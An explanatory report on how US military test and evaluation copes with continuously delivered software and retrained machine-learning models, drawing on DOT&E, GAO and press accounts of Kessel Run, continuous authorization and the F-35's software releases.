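# Continuous software delivery and fixed-version testing of military machine learning

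## How weapons are tested and how military software is now delivered

Military test and evaluation checks whether a weapon does what its users need before they have to rely on it in combat. In the United States, the practice developed around physical equipment such as aircraft, missiles and tanks. A manufacturer completed a design, testers examined it, and officials at the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) decided whether to buy the equipment in quantity. Much military equipment now depends on software that its developers change every few weeks. Some of that software contains machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of vehicles. Developers replace these models as the examples change. A test result for one version of a model may be out of date within weeks, and it is unclear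 how much of the result applies to the next version.

### Three rounds of tests on one design

Traditionally, the contractor tests its own product first. In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the government then look for faults and check the design against its specifications, such as whether the radar detects at the range the contract names or whether the aircraft flies safely. Operational testing comes last. Ordinary military users operate the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, and the testers judge whether a unit can carry out its mission with it. A launcher that meets every specification might still fail operational testing because a tired crew cannot reload it in the dark. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also describes live-fire testing,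 which measures how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how lethal it is.

The Air Force has kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft strictly separate. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both can be fielded. The Air Force declares full operational capability later, often after some years, and the study treats that date as the end of the system's testing and development.

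This process is slow, but testing is only partly to blame. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with about 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Its auditors think that tests mostly reveal problems that optimistic plans had hidden. In *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, Collins and Senechal (2023), who were both test officials in the department, also blame late testing. They argue that because realistic mission trials come near the end, programmes discover serious problems when they have neither the money nor the time to fix them, and often cut functions to meet the deadline. They add that current practice makes no explicit allowance for machine-learning systems that keep changing after they are fielded.

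Testers also need to know exactly which version of a system they are judging. In a frozen baseline, a programme records one configuration of the system, including its parts and software version, then tests that configuration and seeks approval for it. Under the Department of Defense's *Software Products Standards* (1987), a description of the software "as built" took effect when integration began and remained in force until operational testing ended. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, gives the production phase the task of delivering the "product baseline as validated during operational testing".

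Under *Production Representative Test Articles*, older guidance from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office), the office considers whether the contractor built the test articles with the parts, tools and processes of full production. The articles should run the software versions intended for production, and the manuals should be the ones that units will get. One of DOT&E's sample test plans covers 15 Gemini missiles. They match the production missile except for some "white wires" in the guidance module, which fix a problem found late in developmental testing. In production, firmware circuitry will replace the wires. The plan lists this difference so that the office can decide whether it matters.

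The wires illustrate why test evidence belongs to a configuration. A test is an observation of one object on one day. Applying the result to another object requires a reason to expect the two to behave alike in the respects that matter. Two missiles from the same line share drawings, parts and process, which is usually reason enough. For the wired missile and the firmware missile, the reason has to be an engineering argument that the wire joins two points, the new circuit carries the same signal between them, and nothing else has changed. The argument could be wrong, since the circuit might respond more slowly than the wire. But an engineer can write it down, and a tester can check it at the one place where the missiles differ.

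### What Congress requires before full production

According to the National Academies, Congress wrote operational testing into law in stages. In 1971 it required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign those tests to commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office.

A major weapon programme first builds a small batch, known as low-rate initial production, which normally supplies the articles for testing. The central rule in the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* is that the programme may not go beyond that stage until initial operational testing is complete and the Director's report has reached the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress. The Director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand and sets the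 number of articles to buy for the test. Computer modelling, simulation or a study of documents alone does not count as an operational test. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs that they would also do for the system in combat. In the report, the Director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat, so the opinion applies to the configuration that was tested.

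The rule gives the Director no veto. Once the report has arrived, the Pentagon may start full production of a weapon even if the report criticises it. The Pentagon may also send a weapon into use before the production decision, in which case the report follows as soon as practicable. The section sets no further condition for a weapon that changes after that decision, so tests of later upgrades depend largely on the department's own policy.

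The test office's other powers mostly allow it to observe and report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may speak to the Secretary without anyone's consent. The Director may also inspect any department record that the work requires, place observers at operational tests, and report to Congress every year. Congress barred the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. This keeps the office from evaluating its own work, but it also means the office is not in charge of most of the automated tests that software now goes through, because they count as developmental testing.

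These duties attach automatically only to large programmes. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* sets the threshold at an expected total of more than $1 billion for research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Congress has excluded the middle tier, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, and the separate pathway for software. The Director may designate other programmes as major, which then also need an approved plan and a report. Whether the test office examines a fast-moving programme therefore depends a good deal on discretion. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the middle tier lies outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether oversight of it needs an explicit requirement.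 The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, the year the Secretary ordered cuts to its staff.

Even with a lower threshold, the gate would also be hard to apply to software. It comes between a small production batch and a large one, and software has no such step because copying a program to a thousand aircraft costs hardly more than copying it to one.

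### One code change on its way to the user

Continuous delivery means releasing software in small, frequent steps through automated building and testing. The Pentagon calls the way of working behind it DevSecOps, which treats development, security and operations as one continuous process. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) recommends automating tests and security checks and running them as early as possible. A pipeline is the automated chain that builds, tests and releases each version, and a software factory is a military organisation or contractor that runs several pipelines. The Department of Defense test office's manual, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), carries the motto "Software is Never Done" in its diagrams and sets out what should happen at each stage.

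Suppose an air-defence crew's screen shows the altitude of approaching aircraft in metres, and the crew asks for feet. The software team first writes down the request in the crew's terms, agrees on what will count as "done", and considers which threats and mission risks the change affects. A developer then edits one line so that the program multiplies the altitude by 3.281.

The pipeline builds the program and runs a unit test, which checks one small piece alone. An input of 1,000 metres correctly gives 3,281 feet. Other tools scan the code for security weaknesses and check outside components for known vulnerabilities. The pipeline then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the change has broken something that used to work. One fails because the program's low-altitude alarm, which should sound below 150 metres, uses the same altitude figure. An aircraft at 100 metres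 now registers as 328, so the alarm stays silent. The developer finds the line with the alarm's threshold, corrects it and runs everything again.

The stages are separated by control gates, which the Department of Defense defines as mandatory checks with explicit exit criteria. Some gates are automatic, and others require a person's decision. After passing the first gates, the new version enters a test environment, where testers run the whole program with the systems it exchanges data with, and attack it while it runs. It then moves to a staging environment that closely copies the real one, where testers subject it to heavy traffic and some of the crew try the new screen. The regression tests run again in both environments. Before the version reaches all its users, the manual calls for operational testing, certification that the system works with other systems, and a further test of its resistance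 to attack. The programme manager makes the final decision. A factory may also hold a continuous authorization, which allows it to put new versions on a network without a separate security approval for each change, while staff monitor cybersecurity risk. Once the crew is using the new version, operators watch for faults and roll the software back to the earlier version if a serious fault appears.

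The amount of independent testing the change receives varies. Under the manual, programmes should plan tests with realistic missions for each release, but the services' test agencies must run their own operational test only if the data from the development process are insufficient to judge the system. A contractor that owns the factory runs many of the tests and hands over the results. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

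The worry is modest for the altitude display because a reviewer can compare the old and new code, see the line that differs and trace which parts of the program use its result. In a large program the trace is long and reviewers miss things, as the developer missed the alarm, which is why regression tests exist. Even so, a tester knows where to start looking, as with the white wires.

### Training and retraining a model

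A machine-learning model gives the tester much less to go on. Take one that labels vehicles in aerial photographs. It is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs a labelled photograph through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a little in the better direction:

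new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. The computer repeats the step many thousands of times on different photographs. The developers end up with a set of weights, not written rules about turrets or tracks, and they learn how good the weights are by testing them. A fair test needs an independent test set of labelled photographs that the developers have not seen and that were not used in training.

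Such a model becomes outdated. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. The enemy may deploy a new type of vehicle, or an air force may install a camera with a different resolution. The data can also drift when neither side changes its equipment. Snow falls, or the fighting moves from open country into towns, and the scenes gradually stop resembling the training photographs.

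Developers respond by retraining the model on new data or from a new random start, which produces a new version. According to the National Academies, this requires Air Force aircraft to record the sensor data from when the model went wrong and send it back. People must label the data, developers must retrain the model, and testers must evaluate it under both the old conditions and the new ones. In 2023 the National Academies committee judged the Air Force unprepared for this cycle. It added that forward units in a conflict will often lack the bandwidth to send data home and may have to retrain and retest models where they are. Two squadrons that started with the same version could then end up with different ones.

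The developer of a retrained model chooses the data and the settings, and repeated arithmetic then sets the new weights, so no one writes the change directly. Any of the weights may change, and because the model uses the same weights for every kind of vehicle, one that has learned to recognise a new armoured car may begin to mistake an old truck for it. Comparing the two versions yields millions of small numerical differences, from which a reviewer generally cannot tell that the model has become worse at recognising trucks. The engineer with the white wires could argue that everything else was unchanged, but nobody can assume that after retraining a model.

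A new version of a model can score better overall and still make errors that the old version did not. Suppose version 1 mislabels 100 of 1,000 test photographs and version 2 mislabels 80. Those 80 may all be among the 100 that version 1 also got wrong, or all among the 900 that it got right, so the number of new errors could be anywhere from 0 to 80. If the new errors are mostly ambulances labelled as military trucks, version 2 could be more dangerous to use despite its better score.

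Testers could start again with version 2. Tests on stored photographs are quick to repeat, but an operational test takes troops, a range and a good deal of preparation, and the developers may have reached version 3 by the time it is over. The official responsible for certification (a formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use) will therefore often have full results for version 1, much thinner results for version 2, and a record of the retraining between them. The decision then depends on what the official can infer about version 2 from tests of version 1.

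## Kessel Run and continuous authorization

The US Air Force had trouble testing fast-changing software well before it had to test fast-changing models. In 2017 a group of its officers and engineers started Kessel Run, a software factory in Boston, to rewrite the programs the service uses to plan and direct air campaigns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force Software Revolution* reported that Enrique Oti, then Kessel Run's director, hoped other organisations would learn from its mistakes. Many later factories followed its example. Kessel Run's programs are mostly conventional code, which a reviewer can read, so its testers had an easier task than anyone who must judge a retrained model.

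### The software Kessel Run set out to replace

An air operations centre is the headquarters for air operations across a whole region. Its staff pick targets, plan refuelling, coordinate the airspace and write the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft. Their long-serving software, Increment 10.1, is a patchwork of programs from different suppliers. Jeremiah Sanders, who worked in the centres' programme office before helping to set up Kessel Run, described it in GovCIO Media's *How Software Factories Position DOD to Win* as "held together with duct tape and baling wire". He recalled that operators were giving up on it.

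The Air Force first tried to replace 10.1 with one large upgrade, 10.2, which the Pentagon cancelled in January 2018. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Air & Space Ops Center 10.2 RDT&E* lists a total of about $167 million for the upgrade's development line. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2019 that the Air Force had divided the requirements, which remained valid, among five groups of Kessel Run projects and named the future replacement Block 20.

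Kessel Run worked in smaller steps, releasing an application, asking its users what was wrong, then revising it and releasing it again. Air Force programmers sat in pairs with experienced contractors, and nobody wore uniform, partly so that rank would count for less in an argument. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots ‘Back to the Future’*, teams that work this way typically roll out changes every one to four weeks. Ken Kato, one of Kessel Run's first hires, told the magazine that Kessel Run could buy and deploy software in three months, while defence organisations typically took as long as three years.

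That is an insider's estimate of the time to a delivery, not a release rate. DOT&E's reports for fiscal 2022 to 2024 list the releases of the old 10.1 system, about two a year, but give no count of Block 20 releases.

### What reached the operations centres

Kessel Run's best-known success came in 2021, during the evacuation of more than 123,000 people from Afghanistan. Its mission-planning application, Slapshot, suddenly had to handle far more work. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team scaled Slapshot up fast enough to keep the evacuation safe.

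Block 20 went more slowly. Its first "minimum viable" release (the smallest version worth using in real operations) went to the centre that serves US Central Command on 17 and 18 September 2022. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2022 records that the release produced an error-free air tasking order for daily operations in that region. It could not yet support all major combat scenarios, and the trial was too short to show how the system would behave near its peak load. The Air Force expected to have a mature version for the other eight centres in late fiscal 2024, which ended that September. It had planned a series of minimum viable releases as milestones, but the programme office changed its approach late in fiscal 2022 and set no new milestones.

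The Air Force missed that date. In February 2026 the centres still relied on 10.1, and the suite of applications central to Block 20 had only started to reach them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. That month Kessel Run announced another programme, for a "next generation" of operations centres with more artificial intelligence, and aimed to award a contract in June 2027. The announcement does not mention Block 20, so it is unclear how the two are related.

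People who worked at Kessel Run disagree about what went wrong. Bryon Kroger, a founder who left in 2019, thinks it was failing by 2022. The Air Force usually lent it programmers for six months, so half the staff turned over twice a year, and the senior leaders rotated every two years. Beachkofski blames cuts to the training budget for a drift away from the original method. Richard Lopez, who took over in 2022, decided to replace the mixed teams with contractors who would write the code under government engineers. One serving engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had always bought bad software this way. Kroger accepts that contractors should do the work but doubts that the Air Force has enough officials who can write good contracts.

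Lopez handed over to Brian Viola in June 2026 (Blumenstein, *Delivering combat advantage*, an Air Force press article). Kessel Run is now a division of the organisation that manages the service's network of sensors, weapons and command systems. Its work may speed up again. Earlier in June, about 30 of its staff took a two-day course in building applications with AI (Blumenstein, *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*). In July, one of its managers told Air Force scientists that it was automating complex tasks in the cloud so that operators could decide "in milliseconds rather than hours" (Blumenstein, *AF chief scientists track Kessel Run push to modernize DAF Battle Network*). People can't make decisions in milliseconds, so at that speed the software would make most of them, and its correctness would matter more.

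### From an ordinary authority to operate to a continuous one

Before a new version may run on a military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate, accepting the risk that an attacker will get in through it. In the ordinary procedure, a programme categorises its system by how much harm a breach could do. It then selects and installs security controls, such as encryption or smart-card login, and an assessor checks them. The authorising official reads the security plan, a report on the remaining risks and a list of planned repairs, then signs or refuses. Once the system is authorised, the programme monitors it.

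The assessment describes the system at one moment. A factory that changes its software every two weeks would have to keep waiting for new reviews or rely on an old one. Continuous authorization instead judges the organisation that produces the versions. The Pentagon set three conditions for it in a 2022 memo, and its Chief Information Officer's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists what a factory must show to meet them.

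Continuous monitoring means the factory gathers security data automatically and shows it on a dashboard as close to real time as feasible. The authorising official must be able to see test results and scans without asking for a report. The factory sets thresholds in advance, and crossing one triggers an alert. Software may check some controls every second, while a person checks others once a year.

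For active cyber defence, the factory works with a certified cybersecurity provider that detects attacks and responds as they happen. A qualified outside team must also try to break into the development and operational environments, within 90 days and then every year.

The last condition is a secure software supply chain. The factory must build on a platform that follows a Pentagon-approved design, and it must keep a "bill of materials" listing the components of each product. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used component, staff can search these lists to find every affected product.

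A factory can apply for continuous authorization only if it already holds an ordinary authority to operate with no "high" or "very high" findings. Assessors then score its platform, processes and people. They interview staff, check their training and ask for a demonstration of each control gate. The Pentagon's Chief Information Security Officer decides whether to grant the authorization. If a problem later exceeds the agreed thresholds, the cybersecurity provider or the security assessor may start a review, after which the Officer may revoke the continuous authorization. The factory can then fall back on its original authority to operate if the official who granted it agrees.

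The authorization is also limited by location, because software often runs outside the factory that builds it. The DoD CIO gives the example of the Forge, a factory whose software runs on Navy ships. Each ship has its own authority to operate, so the factory and the ships need agreements on how to send new versions to the ships and results back to the factory.

### What the authorization certifies

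Continuous authorization is a certification that concerns only cybersecurity risk. Under the criteria, a factory may deploy software that meets the agreed "risk tolerances" for use inside its boundary. The certification covers the platform and the software that the factory produces and keeps in an approved repository. It does not cover whether an air tasking order is correct or whether a crew can write one in time.

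No item in the criteria requires a factory to add a gate that checks whether its software does its job, although a few passages could be read more broadly. The factory's security plan must cover "verifying the scope of Testing and Evaluation", its measurements should include effects on the mission, and the authorising official must have access to performance data. In context, these are security requirements. The item on testing is listed with penetration tests and searches for vulnerable code, and the effects on the mission are those of "security events". A factory could still add such a gate, and the assessors would then want to see it work.

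*The State of DevSecOps* (DoD CIO, 2025), the Pentagon's own study of its software factories, also presents continuous authorization as a change in cybersecurity practice. It lists testing and evaluation separately, among the practices that the Pentagon still has to adapt to rapid delivery. An authorised factory could therefore comply with the terms of its authorization and still release a secure planning program that sends tankers to the wrong place.

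Suppose that such a factory retrains the model that labels vehicles in aerial photographs, and the new version labels ambulances as military trucks. Only the weights have changed, so the scanners find no new vulnerability and the bill of materials lists the same components. The outside team fails to break in, and the new version passes every security check. After release, staff watch for signs of intrusion, which wrong labels do not produce.

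The supply-chain controls could still establish where the model file came from and make it harder for an enemy to replace it. But the criteria do not mention training data, so the factory does not have to record which photographs were used to train the new weights. Either the factory would have to test the model on labelled photographs in a gate of its own, or operational testers would have to find the error with the ambulances.

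### How testers kept up with the releases

Operational testers had to evaluate two changing systems in the air operations centres, Block 20 and the old 10.1 system, which updates kept running. They made more progress with 10.1. After the programme switched to small, periodic releases in late 2018, an Air Force test squadron began rating each release's risk and setting the amount of testing accordingly. DOT&E reviewed these ratings. The Air Force often combined developmental and operational testing in a single event at a base in Virginia, and sometimes continued the test at a working operations centre.

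In its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E found that the Air Force had not done operational cybersecurity testing on any of the eight releases since October 2018. DOT&E had twice directed the programme in fiscal 2020 to do a full test. It also determined that release 20-06 needed a trial with representative users, but the Air Force judged the risk of COVID-19 to test staff unacceptable and fielded the release without operational testing. The same report nevertheless lists 20-06 among the releases that the Air Force "adequately tested" for effectiveness and suitability, and does not reconcile the two statements.

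The tests that did take place found faults. Release 22-02 failed its first operational test with critical deficiencies. The developers fixed them, repeated the tests and sent the release to a single centre, where, according to DOT&E, the deficiencies came back. The Air Force paused the test for two months to fix them again. The release had passed regression tests and still failed at the first real site, even though it was ordinary code and the testers knew which faults to look for.

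Block 20 had undergone no operational testing by September 2025, although the Air Force kept installing it at numerous sites. Under Pentagon rules, a software programme needs a test strategy approved by DOT&E before it enters its main development phase. The Air Force let Block 20 enter that phase in October 2021 without one. DOT&E returned drafts submitted in November 2021 and June 2023, partly because the division of work between two Air Force test organisations was unclear. It approved a strategy in September 2025, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

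In the meantime, testers mostly observed usability trials of Block 20 run by the programme office, three in fiscal 2023 and two in fiscal 2024. They also observed the software in use during a major exercise. DOT&E did not accept any of these events as an operational test.

DOT&E nevertheless eased its own demands. Its *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2023 calls for a dedicated operational test of both 10.1 and Block 20 every year, with a report after each Block 20 assessment. The fiscal 2024 entry keeps the yearly test for 10.1 but accepts frequent observation of Block 20 instead, with reports only on exceptional findings.

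The Air Force delayed operational testing because, it said, Block 20 was not mature enough to carry out a centre's mission across the whole range of conflict. This is partly reasonable, since a full test of an unfinished system would mainly confirm that it is unfinished. But crews were already using the software, and DOT&E wrote of the "evolving risk that is being imposed on the warfighters". If developers never finish a product, the same reasoning could also justify delaying the test indefinitely. In fiscal 2025 the Air Force again postponed the start of operational testing, from late 2025 to the first three months of 2026, and again cited the system's immaturity.

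Security testing of Block 20 also had gaps, even though security is the focus of continuous authorization. In August 2020 Air Force testers carried out mock attacks on Kessel Run itself. DOT&E reported disciplined defences and some risks to Kessel Run's mission, and wanted further tests because the testers had been limited in the data they could collect and the threats they could imitate. The Air Force planned a test of Block 20's supply chain for fiscal 2024 but did not conduct it that year or the next. In February 2025 testers examined an operations centre where Block 20 was installed, but they got no usable data on Block 20. DOT&E attributed this to operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and inadequate support from the programme office.

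Several official bodies now want testing to run alongside development. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended a move to continuous testing. GAO asked the Pentagon to involve testers in programme planning and to test repeatedly, with steady input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one. DOT&E plans to use data from contractors' tests, early use in the field and the cybersecurity approval process, and to build diagnostic tools into software so that faults show up sooner. The plan would give testers far more data, though much of it would come from the organisations whose work they are judging.

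### Are small changes safer?

Defenders of continuous delivery argue that speed and safety are compatible. If a release with one change breaks something, the developers know where to look, whereas a fault in a release with two years of work could lie in any of a thousand changes or in the way two of them interact. A team that releases often can also close a security hole within days and return to the previous version when a new one fails. They consider a large release more dangerous than it looks, even if it passes a thorough test, because nobody can test all the interactions and users must live with the remaining faults until the next release.

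The cancellation of 10.2 supports part of this case, because the Air Force had spent years on it as a single large upgrade. Two later releases of 10.1 also allow a small comparison. Testing of release 24-09 lasted from October 2024 to April 2025, with extra work at an operations centre because the software and its installation were so complex. The Air Force found it effective with limitations but not suitable. Suitability covers matters such as reliability, maintenance and training. Release 25-05 was tested on schedule in May 2025, and the Air Force found it effective and suitable. The defenders would predict this difference, but two releases are little evidence, and DOT&E does not give their sizes. The problems with 22-02 also stayed at one site because the Air Force had sent the release there first.

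The broader evidence for DevSecOps is weaker than the enthusiasm for it. *The State of DevSecOps* counts more than 50 software factories and reports faster deployment, better security and higher quality where teams have adopted the method well. It draws on available data and interviews with more than 75 leaders and practitioners from 19 software organisations and several test organisations. But the DoD CIO, which sponsored the study, also promotes the method, and the study was meant to set a first baseline, which cannot by itself show that failures have become rarer. The study supports the value of rapid delivery by citing the experience of commercial technology companies, most of which can withdraw a faulty version before it does much harm. An air operations centre can restore last week's software in an hour, but by then crews may already have flown an air tasking order produced with the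 faulty version.

Releases that are each too small to justify an independent test can also add up to a system very different from the one testers last examined. By 2023 DOT&E had issued no new overall assessment of 10.1 since May 2019, explaining that each release since then had been minor. In 2020 it had already recommended that the Air Force examine the security of the system "as modified by eight successive" releases. The defenders' argument therefore works best when someone also tests the combined result from time to time, which DOT&E wanted for Block 20 but did not get.

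The argument's first premise, that each change is small, does not hold for a learned model. Developers can release a retrained model as often as they like, and they can restore the old one exactly, since its weights are just a file. But retraining may shift every weight, so they cannot keep the change small in the sense that matters to a tester. Adding 200 photographs to a training set of 100,000 is a small change to the data, but a tester cannot tell from its size how many of the model's old answers have changed. If one of those answers is now wrong, developers will roll back the model only after someone notices the mistake.

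## The F-35's half-yearly software releases

Kessel Run writes planning software for headquarters on the ground, whereas the F-35 programme tried to bring frequent releases to a fighter aircraft. The aircraft's software runs the radar, combines sensor data and helps the pilot use weapons. Lockheed Martin builds the single-seat F-35 in three variants for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy, and for allied countries. DOT&E covers the aircraft in its annual reports, so outsiders can follow most releases from the first test flight onwards, including the one that never reached the squadrons.

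### From large blocks to small increments

Until April 2018 the programme developed its software in three large blocks. Block 1 supported initial training, Block 2 added advanced training and limited combat capability, and Block 3 was meant to complete the aircraft's combat functions. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then ran the programme, called this "Big Bang development and delivery", according to Inside Defense.

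The F-35 programme named its replacement release process Continuous Capability Development and Delivery. Squadrons would receive a small release every six months that corrected old faults and added some of the new functions planned for Block 4. Defense News' *F-35 program not moving quick enough to get software out on time* (2021) describes four increments of code per release, so that Lockheed Martin could write the software, test it, fix defects and test again.

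The schedule left little time for independent judgement. DOT&E explained in its fiscal 2019 entry that developmental and operational testers would fly each release together and give a verdict within seven days of the last test flight, before either group could fully analyse the data. Training simulators, mission-planning software and other supporting products would still be in development then. The programme would add them later and send the squadrons the whole package, a combination that testers had hardly examined.

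DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* entry for fiscal 2017 had already called the original schedule "not executable" because the programme lacked the test resources to meet it. U.S. House members heard the same doubt at a hearing during the changeover.

### What happened to the releases

The table combines figures from DOT&E's fiscal 2020 entry and its *F-35 Lightning II* entry, published in March 2026. A build is a version of the software that the developers hand to testers.

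| Release | Builds planned | Builds needed | First test flight to fielding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months | Final version fielded in July 2020 |
| 30R05 | 4 | 7 by October 2020 | None | Never fielded |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Fielded five months late, with all planned functions |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | Fielded on its planned date, without some planned functions |
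| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months | Still unfielded in September 2025 |

The programme at first kept to the six-month schedule with 30R04, fielding a version after six months and four builds. It met that deadline by leaving much of the testing to combat units, which then found multiple faults. The developers prepared another version with fixes for 19 deficiencies and 37 reported anomalies, but further discoveries delayed it until July 2020. Operational testers kept flying that version and found eight more deficiencies, two of them in Category 1, the most severe class.

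Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s weapons tester has concerns about the F-35’s new software development* (2020) reported that Robert Behler, then head of DOT&E, had rated the schedule "high risk" early that year. In March 2021 GAO found that new software was still arriving late, Defense News reported. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2021 entry that the programme kept fielding "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software. The programme then lengthened the interval between releases to a year, starting with 30R08, which made its first test flight in December 2021.

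In a separate assessment, DOT&E (2024) concluded that the six-month timeline had not been "achievable or sustainable" and that trying to meet it had delayed new functions relative to the programme's original schedules. That comparison is limited because the original schedules were only plans and might also have slipped. Problems continued under the longer release interval. Operational testers stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of two critical deficiencies and general instability. They resumed limited testing that October, but dedicated operational testing began only in September 2025, during a large exercise. The programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E could not yet judge how effective 30R08 would be in combat. The six-month schedule was therefore not the only problem, and DOT&E put most of the blame on development processes, ground laboratories and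 a fleet of test aircraft that could not keep up.

The early releases brought some benefits. One gave two of the three variants an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, which the services had made a priority. The total number of open deficiencies fell only from 941 in April 2018 to 871 in October 2020, but the number in Category 1, the most serious, fell from 102 to 10. Although some of these may have been reclassified rather than repaired, the programme seems to have made real progress on the worst faults.

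### Fixes that broke other functions

From fiscal 2019, DOT&E repeatedly found that changes meant to add a function or fix a fault had made the software unstable or damaged something else. It attributed this to the way the aircraft's computers, software, weapons and mission data depend on one another. In its fiscal 2022 entry, DOT&E mentioned functions that had stopped working. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in Category 1. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

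Many of the F-35's regression tests need an aircraft in the air, so they cannot be repeated in seconds like a unit test in a software pipeline. According to DOT&E, Lockheed Martin's laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the density and complexity of real targets. The programme had not given its developmental testers enough money for comprehensive regression testing, and it often cut their work short. Operational testers were then still testing a release in flight while squadrons were receiving it.

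Test aircraft were also scarce. A full operational trial needs eight capable aircraft, and because some are always under repair, DOT&E estimates that the programme must plan and pay for 12. Most of the developmental fleet had moved to newer hardware, so operational test crews spent much of fiscal 2025 flying unfinished builds to help the developers find faults.

Frequent releases depend on users reporting what goes wrong, but the F-35's records of failures are poor. When the mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The aircraft's maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them. The official reliability figures therefore understate the problem, and the developers lack a dependable count of how often a fielded version fails.

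Nearly all of these faults arose in ordinary code, where an engineer can trace a change. The F-35's record is therefore evidence about how fast testers can work when each check needs aircraft, crews and a range, but not about how often retraining a model would introduce faults or whether testers would find them.

Updating the F-35's mission data is somewhat more like retraining a model than updating its code is. Mission data files contain the parameters with which the aircraft identifies radar signals and other threats, and a laboratory in Florida prepares a set for each major region. When an opponent changes its radars, the laboratory must change the files, which can alter what the aircraft recognises even if its code stays the same. In 2017 DOT&E expected a fully verified set for the coming operational test to take 12 to 15 months. In 2020 it reported that each of the laboratory's test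 lines had eight high-quality channels for imitating radar signals, although the programme's own study had recommended 16 to 20. The programme had also cut funding for flight tests of new files. Mission data still differ from a trained model because specialists build the files for known signals and can inspect the parameters, whereas nobody chooses a model's individual weights.

### Technology Refresh 3

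While the programme was struggling with 30R08, it was replacing the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays. This upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, supplies the computing power for many Block 4 functions. For the first step, the developers only had to make the functions of 30R07 run on the new hardware in time for deliveries in July 2023.

Test flights began in January 2023, but by the end of that September the programme had completed 32 of the 205 planned, according to DOT&E. The software was so unstable that the services refused the new aircraft for a year, and Lockheed Martin parked them. In July 2024 the services began to accept them with a truncated version of the software, in which the developers had switched off combat functions that older F-35s had. Pilots could use these aircraft for training. By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 158 aircraft with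 the new hardware, and DOT&E counted none of them as combat-capable. The programme had judged two versions of their software unsuitable for operational testing. DOT&E now expects that testing to begin with a third version, 40R03.

The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, during the pause in deliveries. DOT&E had supplied the required operational test report the month before, but the report mainly evaluated Block 3F, the last of the old software blocks, on the earlier hardware. By then, factories were building aircraft with different computers and unfinished software, and nobody had comparable evidence for that combination.

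The upgrade also makes it less clear that frequent releases caused the delays. DOT&E concluded that the programme could not repair the old software and develop the new at the same time. Even without a six-month schedule, the two versions would have competed for engineers, laboratories and test aircraft. The Pentagon has since replaced the release plan with a Block 4 subprogramme that has its own schedule and management.

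### The Joint Simulation Environment

The release plan relied on simulation to reduce the need for test flights. The programme's most ambitious simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly against simulated aircraft and missile batteries, while a digital model called "F-35 In-A-Box" reproduces how their own aircraft behave. Test ranges cannot assemble as many modern air defences as a major opponent could. DOT&E therefore required 64 simulated trials, 42 per cent of all mission trials in the F-35's initial operational test.

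Testers had to validate the simulator before they could rely on it. Validation means comparing its results with measurements from real flights, first for single components, such as a missile model, and then for the components working together. If the simulated radar detects an enemy at 100 kilometres and the real one manages only 80, the trials will overstate the F-35's performance. Officials then accredit the simulator, which means they accept it for a stated use. Validation needs flight data, but DOT&E reported that in 2017 the programme had deleted test points to save time, including some needed to validate the simulation.

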